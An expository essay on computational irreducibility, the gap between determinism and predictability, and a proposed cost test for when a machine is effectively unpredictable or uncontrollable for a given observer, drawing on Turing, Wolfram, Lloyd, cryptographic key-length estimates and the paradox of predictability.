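# Computational irreducibility and whether complex machines can be effectively free or uncontrollable

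## Deterministic machines that cannot be predicted without running them

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with substantially less computation than the process itself performs. The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed the idea in the 1980s for systems that follow simple, fully known rules but still seem to have no formula for where they will end up. If a machine is computationally irreducible, the only way to learn its thousandth state is to work through the states before it.

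The idea comes from physics and the theory of computation. Writers on free will and on the control of artificial intelligence have since taken it up because it casts doubt on something most people assume, that a machine which follows fixed rules must therefore be predictable.

### Determined and predictable

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines a world as deterministic if, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes what happens afterward. This definition does not mention a predictor. Prediction requires someone to state what will happen before it does, to a given accuracy, using particular information and a limited amount of time.

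The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace conflated determinism with predictability in a famous passage of 1820. He imagined an intelligence that could foresee the whole future because it knew every force in nature and the position of every particle, and was powerful enough to analyse all that data. Humans lack that power even when they know the laws and the facts. For finite agents like us, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all". Either can occur without the other. For example, on the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing fixes the moment at which a given radium atom decays, yet a physicist can predict very closely how much of a gram of radium will remain in a century.

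The best-known reason a deterministic system can be hard to predict is that small errors grow. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing gave the example of a single electron whose displacement by a billionth of a centimetre decides whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He said digital computers avoid this problem because they are discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another, and the states are far enough apart that slight physical disturbances make no difference. His example was a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second, with a lever that can hold it still and a lamp that lights in one of the three positions. A small table describes the machine completely. With the lever off, the wheel's position at any time can be calculated directly from the remainder when the number of seconds is divided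 by three.

The Manchester computer of the time was a machine of the same kind, but Turing estimated that it had about 2^165,000 possible states. Nobody can write out a table that long, so predicting the machine means applying its instructions again and again, which takes a lot of calculation. Turing thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially likely to overlook this work, because they assume that a mind that learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He reported that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect.

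### Steps, universal machines and the halting problem

The standard unit for measuring how much work a prediction takes is one step of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that Turing devised in the 1930s. The machine has a finite number of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. At each step, it looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table, which lists what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. The running time of a computation is the number of steps before the machine halts, so a faster chip, which only shortens each step, does not reduce it. Running time usually depends on the length of the input. Adding two numbers of *n* digits by the school method takes roughly *n* column additions, while opening a lock with *n* dials by trial and error may take 10 to the power *n* attempts.

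A universal machine can do the work of any other machine. Its tape holds a description of a second machine and that machine's input, and the universal machine carries out what the second machine would have done. Ordinary computers are universal if they have enough memory. Turing concluded that, "considerations of speed apart", nobody needs to build a new machine for each new task. The qualification about speed is important because universality determines what a machine can compute, but not how many steps the computation will take.

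The halting problem is to determine whether a given machine, started on a given input, will ever stop. Running the machine settles the question if it stops, but a machine still running after a billion steps might stop later or never. Work that Turing published in 1937 implies that no program can answer this question correctly for every machine and every input. Suppose such a program existed, and call it the tester. A programmer could then write a second program that takes the description of any machine, uses the tester to find out whether that machine halts when given its own description, and does the opposite, running forever if the machine halts and halting if it doesn't. Given its own description, the second program would halt if and only if it didn't halt, which is a contradiction, so the tester cannot exist.

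This is a worst-case result, meaning that no method succeeds on every machine or input. It doesn't establish how many a method can succeed on, and a great many programs are easy to judge, such as one that prints a word and stops. The result also applies to questions with no time limit. Anyone can find out whether a machine halts within a thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps. Computational irreducibility concerns bounded questions like this one, which can always be answered, and the only issue is how much computation the answer requires.

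### A rule worked by hand

Wolfram came to the subject through cellular automata, which are simple enough to run with a pencil. The plainest kind is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step all the cells change together, and the new value of a cell depends only on its own present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can show eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the eight, so there are 2 to the power 8, or 256, such rules. The usual numbering reads the eight results as a binary number. Here is Rule 30, since 00011110 is thirty in binary:

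| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Start with a single 1 in a row of 0s. The cell to the left of the 1 has the pattern 001 around it and becomes 1. The cell holding the 1 has 010 and stays 1, and the cell to its right has 100 and becomes 1. Every other cell has 000 and stays 0. The first step therefore gives three 1s in a row. At the next step the middle one of the three has 111 around it and turns to 0, and so on:

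```
Start    0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
Step 1   0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
Step 2   0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0
Step 3   0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0
Step 4   1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

Rule 254, by contrast, gives a 1 for every pattern except 000. From the same start it produces one 1, then three, then five, and after *t* steps a solid block of 2*t* + 1. The row after a million steps is therefore 2,000,001 ones, which anyone can work out without computing the rows in between. The rows of Rule 30 above show no comparable regularity. Computing them cell by cell up to step *t* takes *t*² + 2*t* table lookups, or about a trillion for a million steps.

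Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, used this contrast to show how much more work an irreducible rule can require. Asking for a cell's value after a million steps requires specifying the rule, the starting row and a seven-digit number. With a simple rule, computing the answer takes about as long as reading that input, but with an irreducible rule the work grows with the number of steps, which is exponentially larger than the number of digits needed to write it.

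### What Wolfram claimed, and how much of it is proved

The idea first appeared in Wolfram's 1984 *Scientific American* article, *Computer Software in Science and Mathematics*, whose summary suggested that simulation may be the only way to predict some complicated systems. In the 1985 paper, Wolfram argued that much of theoretical physics has consisted of finding shortcuts. (His later example is the formula for a single idealised planet, which gives its position on any future date without tracing the orbit.) A shortcut requires the predictor to compute in a more sophisticated way than the system does. But a universal computer is probably as powerful as any physical device can be. So if the system is a universal computer, Wolfram reasoned, no predictor can in general work out its behaviour faster than it unfolds, and the only options are to simulate it directly or observe it.

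Wolfram extended his argument in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). It was already known from chaos theory that prediction requires complete initial conditions as well as the rules. Wolfram argued that even with both, prediction can take almost as many computational steps as the system's own evolution, and he proposed that this is the normal case. His Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that almost all processes that are not "obviously simple" amount to computations of equivalent sophistication. On this view, there is a highest level of sophistication, and nearly everything that looks complicated has reached it, including brains and very small programs. Wolfram concluded that there is always a shortcut for predicting behaviour that repeats or forms nested patterns, but practically never for other behaviour.

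Some of this has been proved. Universal machines exist, and no program solves the halting problem. Some cellular automata are known to be universal, including Rule 110, one of the 256 rules of the kind described above. For a universal automaton with unlimited room, no general method can decide whether a starting pattern will eventually die out. If the row has only *n* cells, the question can always be answered, because the row has at most 2 to the power *n* states and must eventually repeat itself. Wolfram wrote that there is "presumably" no fast general method for the finite case, since that claim depends on a conjecture in complexity theory that is widely believed but unproved.

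The rest is conjecture, and Wolfram worded it fairly carefully in 1985. He called the more complicated automata in his illustration "probably" irreducible, "expected" the same of most chaotic systems, and labelled the claim that irreducible problems are common in physics a thesis. Proving that a rule is universal would not settle the matter either. As Wolfram points out in the book, universality means that some starting rows lead to a sophisticated computation. It does not establish what the rule does from a simple start, such as a single 1.

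Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence has no proof. He presents it as partly a law of nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition, and he allows that observation could contradict the law and that the supposed fact could be "an incorrect deduction". He also guesses that almost any statement that is easy to prove by ordinary mathematics will turn out to be largely irrelevant to the true principle. The principle is therefore hard to confirm and about as hard to refute, especially since two of its terms, "almost all" and "obviously simple", have no exact definition. *Mathematical results related to the heuristic Principle of Computational Equivalence* (Rodríguez Caballero, 2020), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, calls the principle a heuristic statement and asks whether anyone knows of theorems that bear on it.

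Even if the principle is true, it does not quite establish irreducibility. Two procedures can compute the same thing but take very different amounts of time. Adding the whole numbers from one to a million, one at a time, takes about a million additions, while the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the same total in three operations on the same computer. Equal sophistication therefore does not rule out a shortcut, and whether a machine has one must be investigated case by case.

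### Turing's untried values

More than thirty years before Wolfram's papers, Turing gave a small example of a machine whose behaviour an outsider could not predict. He was answering the objection that people cannot be machines because no set of rules of conduct covers everything they do. Turing agreed that no such set exists, but argued that people might still obey laws of behaviour that nobody has found. He doubted that observation would always reveal such laws, even where they exist. If it did, a thousand years of watching a discrete-state machine should be enough to predict what it will do.

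Turing countered this with a program of his own on the Manchester computer, which used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough about the program from its replies to predict its response to an untried number. Simply collecting replies would not help. There are about 10¹⁶ possible inputs, so at two seconds each a full list would take over 600 million years. The thousand years that Turing allowed would yield about 16 billion replies, fewer than two for every million possible inputs.

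Turing did not publish the program, and he challenged readers to predict its replies without proving that they couldn't. His example is also not a case of computational irreducibility as Wolfram later defined it, because the difficulty for an outsider is that the program is hidden. A colleague with a copy of the program and a second machine could have had any reply in two seconds. To predict a reply before the first machine gave it, the colleague would have needed a head start or a faster computer.

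In the same paper Turing mentions computers with a random element, and remarks that people sometimes credit them with free will, "though I would not use this phrase myself". He adds that an observer cannot normally tell such a machine from one that bases its choices on the digits of π. Wolfram went further and offered irreducibility as an explanation of how people who follow definite rules can still have free will. Yet if a machine's rules and starting state are known, someone with enough computing power and time can calculate any fixed number of its steps. People routinely give up on predictions because the calculation would take too much of either. This leaves open whether a machine is effectively free when predicting its behavior takes more effort than the prediction is worth.

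## Who predicts what, how accurately, and what the answer is worth

The cost test is a proposal for deciding such cases. Under this test, a machine is effectively free of an observer, on a given question, when every available way of predicting or controlling the machine requires resources worth more to the observer than the stake. The observer is whoever wants to predict or steer the machine, and can be a person, a company or another machine. The stake is what the observer gains, or avoids losing, by acting on a correct prediction or by steering the outcome.

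### Five things to settle first

Whether a machine is predictable is too vague a question to answer unless it specifies who is predicting what, how accurately, by when, and for what stake. Take Turing's hidden program, which replied to one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. A colleague with a copy of the program has information that an outsider who sees only the replies lacks. Either might try to predict the whole reply, or only whether it will be odd or even, which anyone can guess correctly half the time. A forecaster who gets odd or even right 60% of the time hasn't worked out the program, but could make a living betting on it. The prediction has to come within two seconds, before the machine replies, and Turing named no prize for getting it right.

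With the observer, question, accuracy, deadline and stake in place, the test is a short calculation. Let V₀ be the amount the observer can expect to gain, on average, by acting on what it already knows. If it first uses a prediction method *m* and then picks its best action in the light of the forecast, it can expect V(*m*), and using the method costs *c*(*m*). The machine is effectively free of the observer's predictions if

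V(*m*) − V₀ − *c*(*m*) ≤ 0 for every available prediction method *m*.

Control means bringing the machine's behaviour into a chosen set of outcomes and keeping it there, with or without a prediction. If W(*k*) is what the observer can expect to gain by using a control method *k*, the machine is effectively uncontrollable for that observer if

W(*k*) − V₀ − *c*(*k*) ≤ 0 for every available control method *k*.

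The cost test requires both conditions because someone who lacks the resources to predict where a bull will run may still have enough to fence it in. A method is available if the observer knows of it, can pay for it and can finish before the deadline. Its cost covers everything the observer gives up, including time spent gathering data and any damage to the machine. LibreTexts' *What Qualifies as a Computationally Infeasible Attack* suggests pricing the computation at a cloud provider's rates, which puts its cost in the same unit as the stake.

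To show that a machine is effectively free, someone has to rule out every method of predicting it, including those that give only a rough answer. It is much easier to show that a machine isn't effectively free, because one feasible method is enough.

### What a forecast is worth

Economists call the difference V(*m*) − V₀ the value of information. A forecast has value only if it could lead the observer to act differently. A farmer who has already sown wheat gains nothing this year from learning that barley would have done better.

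Suppose a machine will output either yes or no, and an observer wins $100 by naming the output in advance. The observer has no idea which is more likely, so a guess is worth $50 on average. A forecast that is right with probability *a*, whichever the output is, raises the expected winnings to 100*a* dollars. The forecast is therefore worth 100*a* − 50 dollars, as long as *a* is at least one half. (A forecast that is nearly always wrong is just as useful, because the observer can bet against it.)

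An exact forecast is worth $50. If the only way to get one is to run a copy of the machine, and the run costs $60, the observer should not buy it. But a rough forecast that is right 80% of the time is worth $30, and at a price of $10 it is a good purchase. The table gives the observer's net gain from each forecast at several stakes:

| Prize for a correct answer | Exact forecast, cost $60 | 80% forecast, cost $10 |
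|---|---|---|
| $30 | −$45 | −$1 |
| $100 | −$10 | +$20 |
| $200 | +$40 | +$50 |
| $1,000 | +$440 | +$290 |

If these are the only two methods, the machine is effectively free of the observer's predictions only at $30, of the stakes in the table. The $100 row shows how an argument from computational irreducibility to freedom can go wrong. Irreducibility makes the exact answer expensive, but a rough answer may still be cheap, and this observer needs only a rough answer. At $1,000 the exact forecast is also worth buying, and it is the better purchase.

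The value of a forecast can depend just as much on what the observer already knows. Suppose a second observer has watched the machine and learned that it outputs yes nine times out of ten. By always betting on yes, this observer wins $90 on average. The 80% forecast, which was worth $30 to the first observer, is worth nothing to the second, because even when it predicts no, the chance of a no is only about 31%, and the observer should still bet on yes.

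The value of a forecast also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. One smoke detector may catch every fire but give frequent false alarms, while another never gives a false alarm but misses some fires. A hospital and a foundry could reasonably choose differently. The economists Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, trace the study of such comparisons to David Blackwell's 1953 work, which led to a ranking of information sources that is incomplete because, for some pairs, neither source is better for every decision. No single scale of predictability could therefore replace the stake in the cost test.

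### Where the test comes from

Nobody appears to have published the cost test in exactly this form. It combines ideas from game theory, cryptography and a popular book on physics.

The closest formal analogue is a bet that Halpern and Pass (2014) use in *Algorithmic Rationality* to introduce a theory of games in which computation has a cost. A player sees a random odd *n*-bit number and can say whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and a player who declines gets $1. Under traditional game theory, which treats computation as free, the player should work out the answer however long the number is. Halpern and Pass make the payoff also depend on the cost of the computation. Once the number is long enough, working out the answer costs more than the extra dollar it can earn.

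The bet also shows that the accuracy an observer needs depends on the stake. A player who is right with probability *p* expects 2*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) dollars, which is more than the safe dollar only if *p* is above about 99.9%. A forecast that is right 99% of the time would be worth $49 in the yes/no example but nothing here, because the player would still do better to take the safe dollar.

Primes become rarer as numbers get longer. Among odd numbers of more than about 2,900 binary digits, fewer than one in a thousand is prime, so a player can answer "composite" every time, without any calculation, and average more than $1. This makes the long calculation worth even less than before, and it means that V₀ has to include whatever the observer can infer without calculating.

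Halpern and Pass assume that players already know what resources each program needs to run and which program is best for the game. An observer facing an unfamiliar machine usually knows neither, and has to add the resources needed to find out to the total.

Cryptographers compare cost and value much as in the cost test, although an attacker usually wants to recover a hidden message rather than predict future behaviour. A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key, and someone without the key can try every possible key. The mathematician John Nash, in letters quoted in LibreTexts' *Basing Cryptography on Limits of Computation*, wrote that a short stretch of scrambled text is usually enough to determine the key in principle. He added that if the computation took long enough, the cipher could still be secure "in a practical sense". Cryptographers call the minimum effort needed to break a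 cipher its work factor. According to Microsoft's *Objective of Modern Cryptography Systems*, an attack should cost much more than the protected information is worth.

In *The Grand Design* (2010), Hawking and Mlodinow make a similar comparison for free will. They accept that the laws of nature determine what people do. But to predict a person's behavior from those laws, someone would need to know the initial state of each of the thousand trillion trillion molecules in the body and solve roughly as many equations. They joke that the calculation would last billions of years, far too long to help anyone who needs to duck a punch. The example contains most of the elements of the cost test, since the person ducking has a question, a deadline and something to lose.

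Hawking and Mlodinow conclude that free will is an effective theory, which in physics is a framework that models certain phenomena without describing all the underlying processes. For example, physicists can calculate the gravitational force between a person and the earth from a few numbers, such as the person's total mass, without tracking every atom. A later passage of their book, reproduced on Goodreads, applies the idea to an alien that might be a robot. In principle, someone could identify a robot by predicting its actions, but the equations for a human-sized machine are unmanageable. Hawking and Mlodinow therefore attribute free will to any complex being, as "an admission of our inability to do the calculations".

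This argument considers only the most demanding method of prediction, which is to calculate the path of every particle. People do sometimes duck in time, because they watch the other person's shoulder instead of calculating the paths of molecules. A human-sized robot that tightens the same bolt every nine seconds has about as many particles as the alien, yet anyone can predict it after watching for a minute. In the physicists' own example of gravity, calculating every atom's pull is hopeless, but using the total mass gives an excellent answer. A large number of particles therefore doesn't show that a being passes the test, which requires every method of prediction to take too many resources.

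### Observers who can change course

The value of a long-range forecast also depends on whether the observer can change plans later. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a summary from the American Economic Association, contrasts farmers, who choose a crop once at the start of the season, with planners who can adjust repeatedly as new information arrives. The planners have less need for long-range forecasts.

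Millner and Heyen studied this with a mathematical model in an article whose final version appeared in 2021. In the 2018 version, a decision-maker chooses a number in every period, such as the level of a tax. She loses half the square of the distance between her number and the ideal one for that period. She also loses α/2 times the square of any change from her previous number, where α sets the size of the penalty for adjusting. Because the change is squared, she loses more from one large jump than from several small steps that add up to it, so she has a reason to look ahead. In every period she receives new forecasts for all later periods, and their accuracy can vary with how far ahead the period is.

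If changing the number causes no loss, she picks the number that looks best for the current period, and forecasts of later periods don't help her until those periods are close. If changing it causes an extremely large loss, she leaves it alone. In between, her best choice is a weighted average of the present setting and the settings she expects to be ideal now and later. Millner and Heyen regard α = 3 as fairly large. At that value, if a loss in the next period counts 95% as much as a loss now, their formula gives a weight of 58% to the present setting, 19% to the current period's expected ideal, 11% to the next period's, and only about 0.05% to the one ten periods ahead.

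A forecast of the distant future still has some value because it leaves a decision-maker better informed as the date approaches, but by then shorter-range forecasts provide much of the same information. Millner and Heyen conclude that short-run predictability can be much more important than long-run predictability, even when adjustment is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain.

The decision-maker in this model adjusts only her own choices and can't influence the world, so the result isn't strictly about controlling a machine. But it does affect which question an observer needs to answer. Suppose someone has to bet today on one cell of Rule 30's millionth row. The trillion or so table lookups may cost far more than the bet is worth. Another observer, who can watch the rows appear and place a new bet before each one, needs only one lookup per bet. Rule 30 may therefore be effectively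 free of an observer who has to predict a distant row, even though it is easy to predict one row at a time.

### Relative to whom

The verdict can differ between observers on the same day, even if they ask the same question. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) estimated how long attackers with different budgets would take to find a key for the Data Encryption Standard, then perhaps the most widely used cipher. Its keys have 56 binary digits. These were the estimates, using the technology of late 1995:

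| Attacker's budget | Equipment | Time to find one key |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | off-the-shelf chips | about a year and a half |
| $300,000 | off-the-shelf chips | 19 days |
| $300,000 | custom chips | 3 hours |
| $10 million | custom chips | 6 minutes |
| $300 million | custom chips | 12 seconds |

A secret that lost its value after a month was safe from the attacker with $10,000 but not from any of the others. The cost per key also depends on how many keys the attacker wants. Blaze and colleagues put it at $38 with custom chips, assuming the attacker keeps the equipment busy for three years. Someone who builds the $300,000 machine only to read a single message pays $300,000 for one key.

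If predictability depends on the observer, it may seem a poor test of freedom, because freedom sounds like something a machine either has or lacks. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, answers a similar objection, that predictability is in the eye of the beholder. He agrees that one observer may be able to predict a system that another cannot, so he asks what the best possible observer could do. On his definition, a system is predictable if any technology consistent with the laws of physics would let an outsider learn enough about it, without destroying it, to calculate reliable probabilities for its behaviour. The technology need not exist yet. He points out that physicists asking whether information can get from one place to another don't care whether a phone line connects the two.

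An ideal observer suits Aaronson's purpose, which is to find out whether physics itself, through quantum limits on measuring and copying, might prevent anyone from predicting a human brain. It doesn't suit a test based on how much computation an actual observer can do. An ordinary digital computer can be copied exactly, and Aaronson treats such computers as a standard example of predictable systems. His ideal observer could therefore predict a deterministic program even if the program had no shortcut.

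The results of the cost test are therefore relative to the observer, but they aren't a matter of opinion. Whether a house is affordable depends on the buyer, yet once the price and the buyer's income are known, the buyer can be wrong about it. A claim that a machine is effectively free is likewise incomplete until it names the observer, because the company that built the machine and a customer who rents it may give opposite answers and both be right.

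### Verdicts that expire

Cheaper computing can make a forecast worth buying even if the machine being forecast hasn't changed. Blaze and colleagues used the rule of thumb that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. They expected that within ten years the attacker with $10,000 would need less than a week per key, down from a year and a half. At the same rate, if the $60 price of the exact forecast in the yes/no example is entirely for computing, it would fall below the forecast's $50 value in about five months.

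Harder questions can offset the falling price of computation. For Rule 30, predicting twice as far ahead takes about four times as many lookups, so an observer with a fixed budget would need three years of progress at that rate to double the distance. A cipher's designer can offset the falling price much more easily, because each extra binary digit in the key doubles the number of possible keys and adds little to the work of using the cipher. To keep data secure for another 20 years, Blaze and colleagues recommended adding about 14 binary digits.

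These calculations assume that the attacker has to try the keys one by one. Blaze and colleagues warn that there is no definitive way to tell whether a cipher has a shortcut, and that many cryptographers would use keys at least twice as long as the paper's calculation requires. The discovery of a new method can make a key length inadequate in a day, whereas falling computer prices do so gradually enough to allow some warning.

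### Machines nobody cares about

If a correct prediction is worth nothing to someone, no method that takes any effort is worthwhile. Turing's three-position wheel is about as predictable as a machine can be, yet it is effectively free of everyone who has no interest in where it stops. If somebody offers $1,000 for the correct position, the wheel is no longer effectively free of anyone who can predict it by dividing by three.

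This result is sensible advice about spending money, because nobody should pay for an answer that makes no difference, but it is useless as a description of the machine. A prisoner whose guards have lost interest may be able to walk out, and is freer in that practical sense, but we learn nothing about the prisoner from the guards' boredom. The result discredits the cost test only if someone treats "effectively free", on its own, as a fact about the machine's complexity or will.

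The stake at which the verdict would change is more informative. In the yes/no example, the exact forecast is worth half the prize, so it pays once the prize is above $120. The 80% forecast is worth three tenths of the prize and pays above $33.33. Below $33.33 neither method is worth buying, so that is the machine's break-even stake for this observer. For Turing's wheel, the break-even stake is a tiny fraction of a cent. The break-even stake separates machines that are hard to predict from those that nobody has bothered to predict, although it still depends on the observer and the date.

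Blaze and colleagues report that an attacker with $300 million could recover about five 75-digit cipher keys a year, at a cost of $19 million each. That cost is in effect the break-even stake, so, they remark, victims would have to be very valuable targets.

A machine can be effectively free of each observer in a group but not of the group as a whole, because observers with small stakes can split the price of a forecast. Suppose a thousand people would each gain $50 from the exact forecast that costs $60. None of them should buy it alone, but together they can buy it once for six cents each. Similarly, Blaze and colleagues argue that the $300 million machine might be hard to justify against one target but makes sense against a cipher used around the world.

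## The least that prediction can cost for machines in general

A machine's break-even stake depends on the most efficient way of predicting it, and an observer can rarely be sure of having found that way. A theorem that set the minimum resources needed to predict every machine would make the search unnecessary. Two arguments in *A Turing test for free will*, by the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd (2013), resemble such a theorem but set no minimum for most of the machines an observer is likely to meet. A simpler argument sets a maximum and is more useful to someone applying the cost test.

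### Deciders with no deadline

Lloyd uses "decider" to mean anything that takes in a problem, processes it and answers yes or no. A thermostat is a decider, and so is a dog choosing whether to fight or flee. He assumes that a Turing machine can in principle simulate whatever goes on inside a decider, because computers can simulate the known laws of physics. He then numbers the machines. Given problem *k*, decider number *d* outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no, or runs forever without answering.

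A perfect predictor would compute a function *f*(*d*, *k*) that equals decider *d*'s answer to problem *k* if there is one, and F, for "fail", if there isn't. No program can compute *f* for every decider and every problem. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any given Turing machine halts by checking whether *f* gives F, and Turing proved that no program can do this for every machine.

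Lloyd writes that some deciders can always be predicted and every decider can be predicted some of the time, but not all decisions can be predicted all the time. A predictor that is allowed to make mistakes must still fail in some fraction of cases, although better programs can reduce that fraction. He concedes that the result may not matter in practice, because the proof gives the decider unlimited time, whereas a dog choosing between fighting and fleeing has only until the other dog arrives.

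### Deciders with a deadline

In his second argument, Lloyd therefore gives every decider a time limit and counts a failure to answer in time as a no. If the descriptions of the decider and the problem total *n* bits, the decider gets T(*n*) steps, where T is a function that grows with *n*. A predictor can now always find the answer by running the decider up to the limit. Lloyd asks whether a predictor could always be at least as fast as the decider.

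To answer it he adapts a proof that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Imagine an endless table with a row for each decider and a column for each problem, in which every entry is the answer that the decider gives within its limit. The top corner might look like this:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Decider 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
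| Decider 3 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Decider 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |

The bold entries on the diagonal show each decider's answer when the problem is its own number. Suppose a predictor could work out any entry within the decider's time limit. A programmer could use it to build a new decider, *g*, which takes a number *k*, runs the predictor to find decider *k*'s answer to problem *k*, and outputs the opposite. In Lloyd's notation, *g*(*k*) = NOT *f*(*k*, *k*). For the four problems above, *g* outputs 1, 0, 1, 0, so it differs from each of the four deciders on at least one problem.

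But *g* is a decider that keeps to the time limit, so it must have a row of its own somewhere in the table. When *g* receives its own number, its answer has to be the opposite of itself. This is a contradiction, so no such predictor exists, and any general method of prediction "must sometimes take longer" than the decider does. (Lloyd's sketch ignores the few steps that *g* needs to copy its own number. If we count them, the proof rules out a predictor that always beats the limit by more than that small margin.)

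Hartmanis and Stearns's result is an early form of the time hierarchy theorem: with a sufficiently longer time limit, machines can answer yes-or-no questions that no machine can answer within the shorter one. Lloyd notes that *g* can be computed in a number of steps proportional to T². In 1966 Hennie and Stearns showed how one machine with several tapes can imitate any other in time proportional to T log T. For a limit of a billion steps, ignoring constant factors, T log T is about 30 billion steps, while T² is a billion billion.

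### Which deciders are hard to predict

*g* starts the predictor on *g*'s own case and waits for an answer. If the predictor is always right but sometimes slow, the time limit passes first, *g*'s silence counts as a no, and the predictor later correctly outputs no. The slow case that the proof guarantees is therefore a decider that contains a copy of the predictor and is designed to contradict it. Adding idle instructions to *g* gives infinitely many more slow cases, but they all have the same design. The proof provides no information about deciders built for other purposes.

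Many such deciders can be predicted with a shortcut. For example, one decider might add the whole numbers from 1 to *k*, one at a time, and output yes if the total is even. A predictor needs only the last two digits of *k*, because the total is even exactly when *k* leaves a remainder of 0 or 3 on division by four. This decider has a row in Lloyd's table, but the theorem is compatible with a predictor that handles it and a great many others almost instantly.

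Lloyd sometimes claims more than he proves. He writes that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must do at least as much computation as we do "on average", and that "You can't short cut the decision making process." But his theorem is a worst-case result. A claim about the average would need an assumption about how often each decider and each problem comes up, and Lloyd makes none. Krumm and Müller (2021) repeat the stronger reading in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, where they introduce his argument as showing that prediction "typically" takes longer than deciding, although they then quote his more careful version.

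An appendix to Lloyd's paper contains a good counterexample to the stronger reading. For years, Lloyd and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time and feel that anything was possible, but he admits that he always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos and that his wife always knew he would.

### Predicting oneself

Lloyd was perhaps more interested in why he couldn't predict his own order. He extends the second argument to universal deciders, which can simulate any decider, including themselves. The same diagonal construction implies that such a decider can't always answer questions about its own decisions within the time it takes to make them. He concludes that simulating yourself is less efficient than being yourself. Again, this is true only in some cases, since a program that always outputs yes could store that fact and predict itself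 in one step.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued before Lloyd's proof that a system has special trouble predicting itself, in a two-part 1950 article on indeterminism in classical physics. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find three arguments in Popper's article. Two are that a physical predictor can't describe its own act of describing and can't hold enough information about itself. The third uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent mathematical system rich enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Popper inferred that a computer can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a question of this kind about its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a predictor that returns an error message to every mathematical question, which would make its response perfectly predictable.

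Donald MacKay, a British brain researcher, took a different approach in a series of works that began in 1960. Takács reconstructs the version from MacKay's 1967 lecture in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. Suppose the brain is as mechanical as a clock, and a computer predicts what it will do without disturbing it. If the brain's owner then learns the prediction, the brain changes, and the prediction may be out of date because it was based on the earlier state. The computer can calculate again from the new state, but if the owner learns the new result too, the brain changes again.

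Takács concludes that the agent can never get ahead of this process. That doesn't follow, because a changed brain can still make the same decision. For example, someone who hears at noon that she will have lunch at one o'clock usually does.

### Machines that do the opposite

The possibilities are easy to list for a machine that receives a prediction, 0 or 1, and then outputs 0 or 1. It can respond in only four ways:

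| Type of machine | Output after hearing 0 | Output after hearing 1 | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always outputs 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conforms | 0 | 1 | either |
| Does the opposite | 1 | 0 | neither |

MacKay's argument therefore needs a contrary agent to prove that the prediction must fail. Several philosophers described such an agent in the 1960s and 1970s, in what is now called the paradox of predictability. In Rummens and Cuypers's version, the predictor is part of a deterministic universe but has perfect information and unlimited computing speed. It must print its prediction P at a fixed time, and the machine sees the printout before acting. If the machine always does the opposite, a correct prediction would have to satisfy P = not-P.

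A very simple device can prevent a predictor from correctly announcing what the device will do. Takács borrows the example of a box with a red bulb and a blue bulb, one of which will light at noon. The predictor must press a button by 11:59 if it expects blue, and leave the button alone if it expects red. A small circuit then lights the red bulb if the button is on and the blue bulb if it is off. The predictor fails despite having all the information it needs. If its policy is to leave the button alone whenever it finds no consistent answer, everyone, including the predictor, can work out that the blue bulb will light, but the predictor still can't correctly announce it.

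The paradox therefore has very little to do with how much computation prediction takes. Unlimited computing power doesn't help the predictor, and working out how the box will respond to either announcement takes almost none. Syrakos (2023), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, argues that the paradox shows only that nobody can predict something while acting to make the prediction false.

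I. J. Good's *Free will and speed of computation* (1971), a three-page note, gives computing power a larger role. According to Rummens and Cuypers, Good was one of several writers who thought the paradox depended on how fast the two sides can calculate. The predictor makes a second, secret prediction that allows for the machine's reaction to the first. If the machine discovers the second prediction, it reacts to that one too, and the faster calculator wins. Rummens and Cuypers object that a predictor could win simply by waiting until the machine has no time left to react, which would hardly count as prediction. They therefore require the prediction to be announced at a fixed time well before the event. Their objection is fair if the question is whether prediction is possible in principle. Good's race is more relevant to how much computation prediction requires, because its result depends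 on each side's resources.

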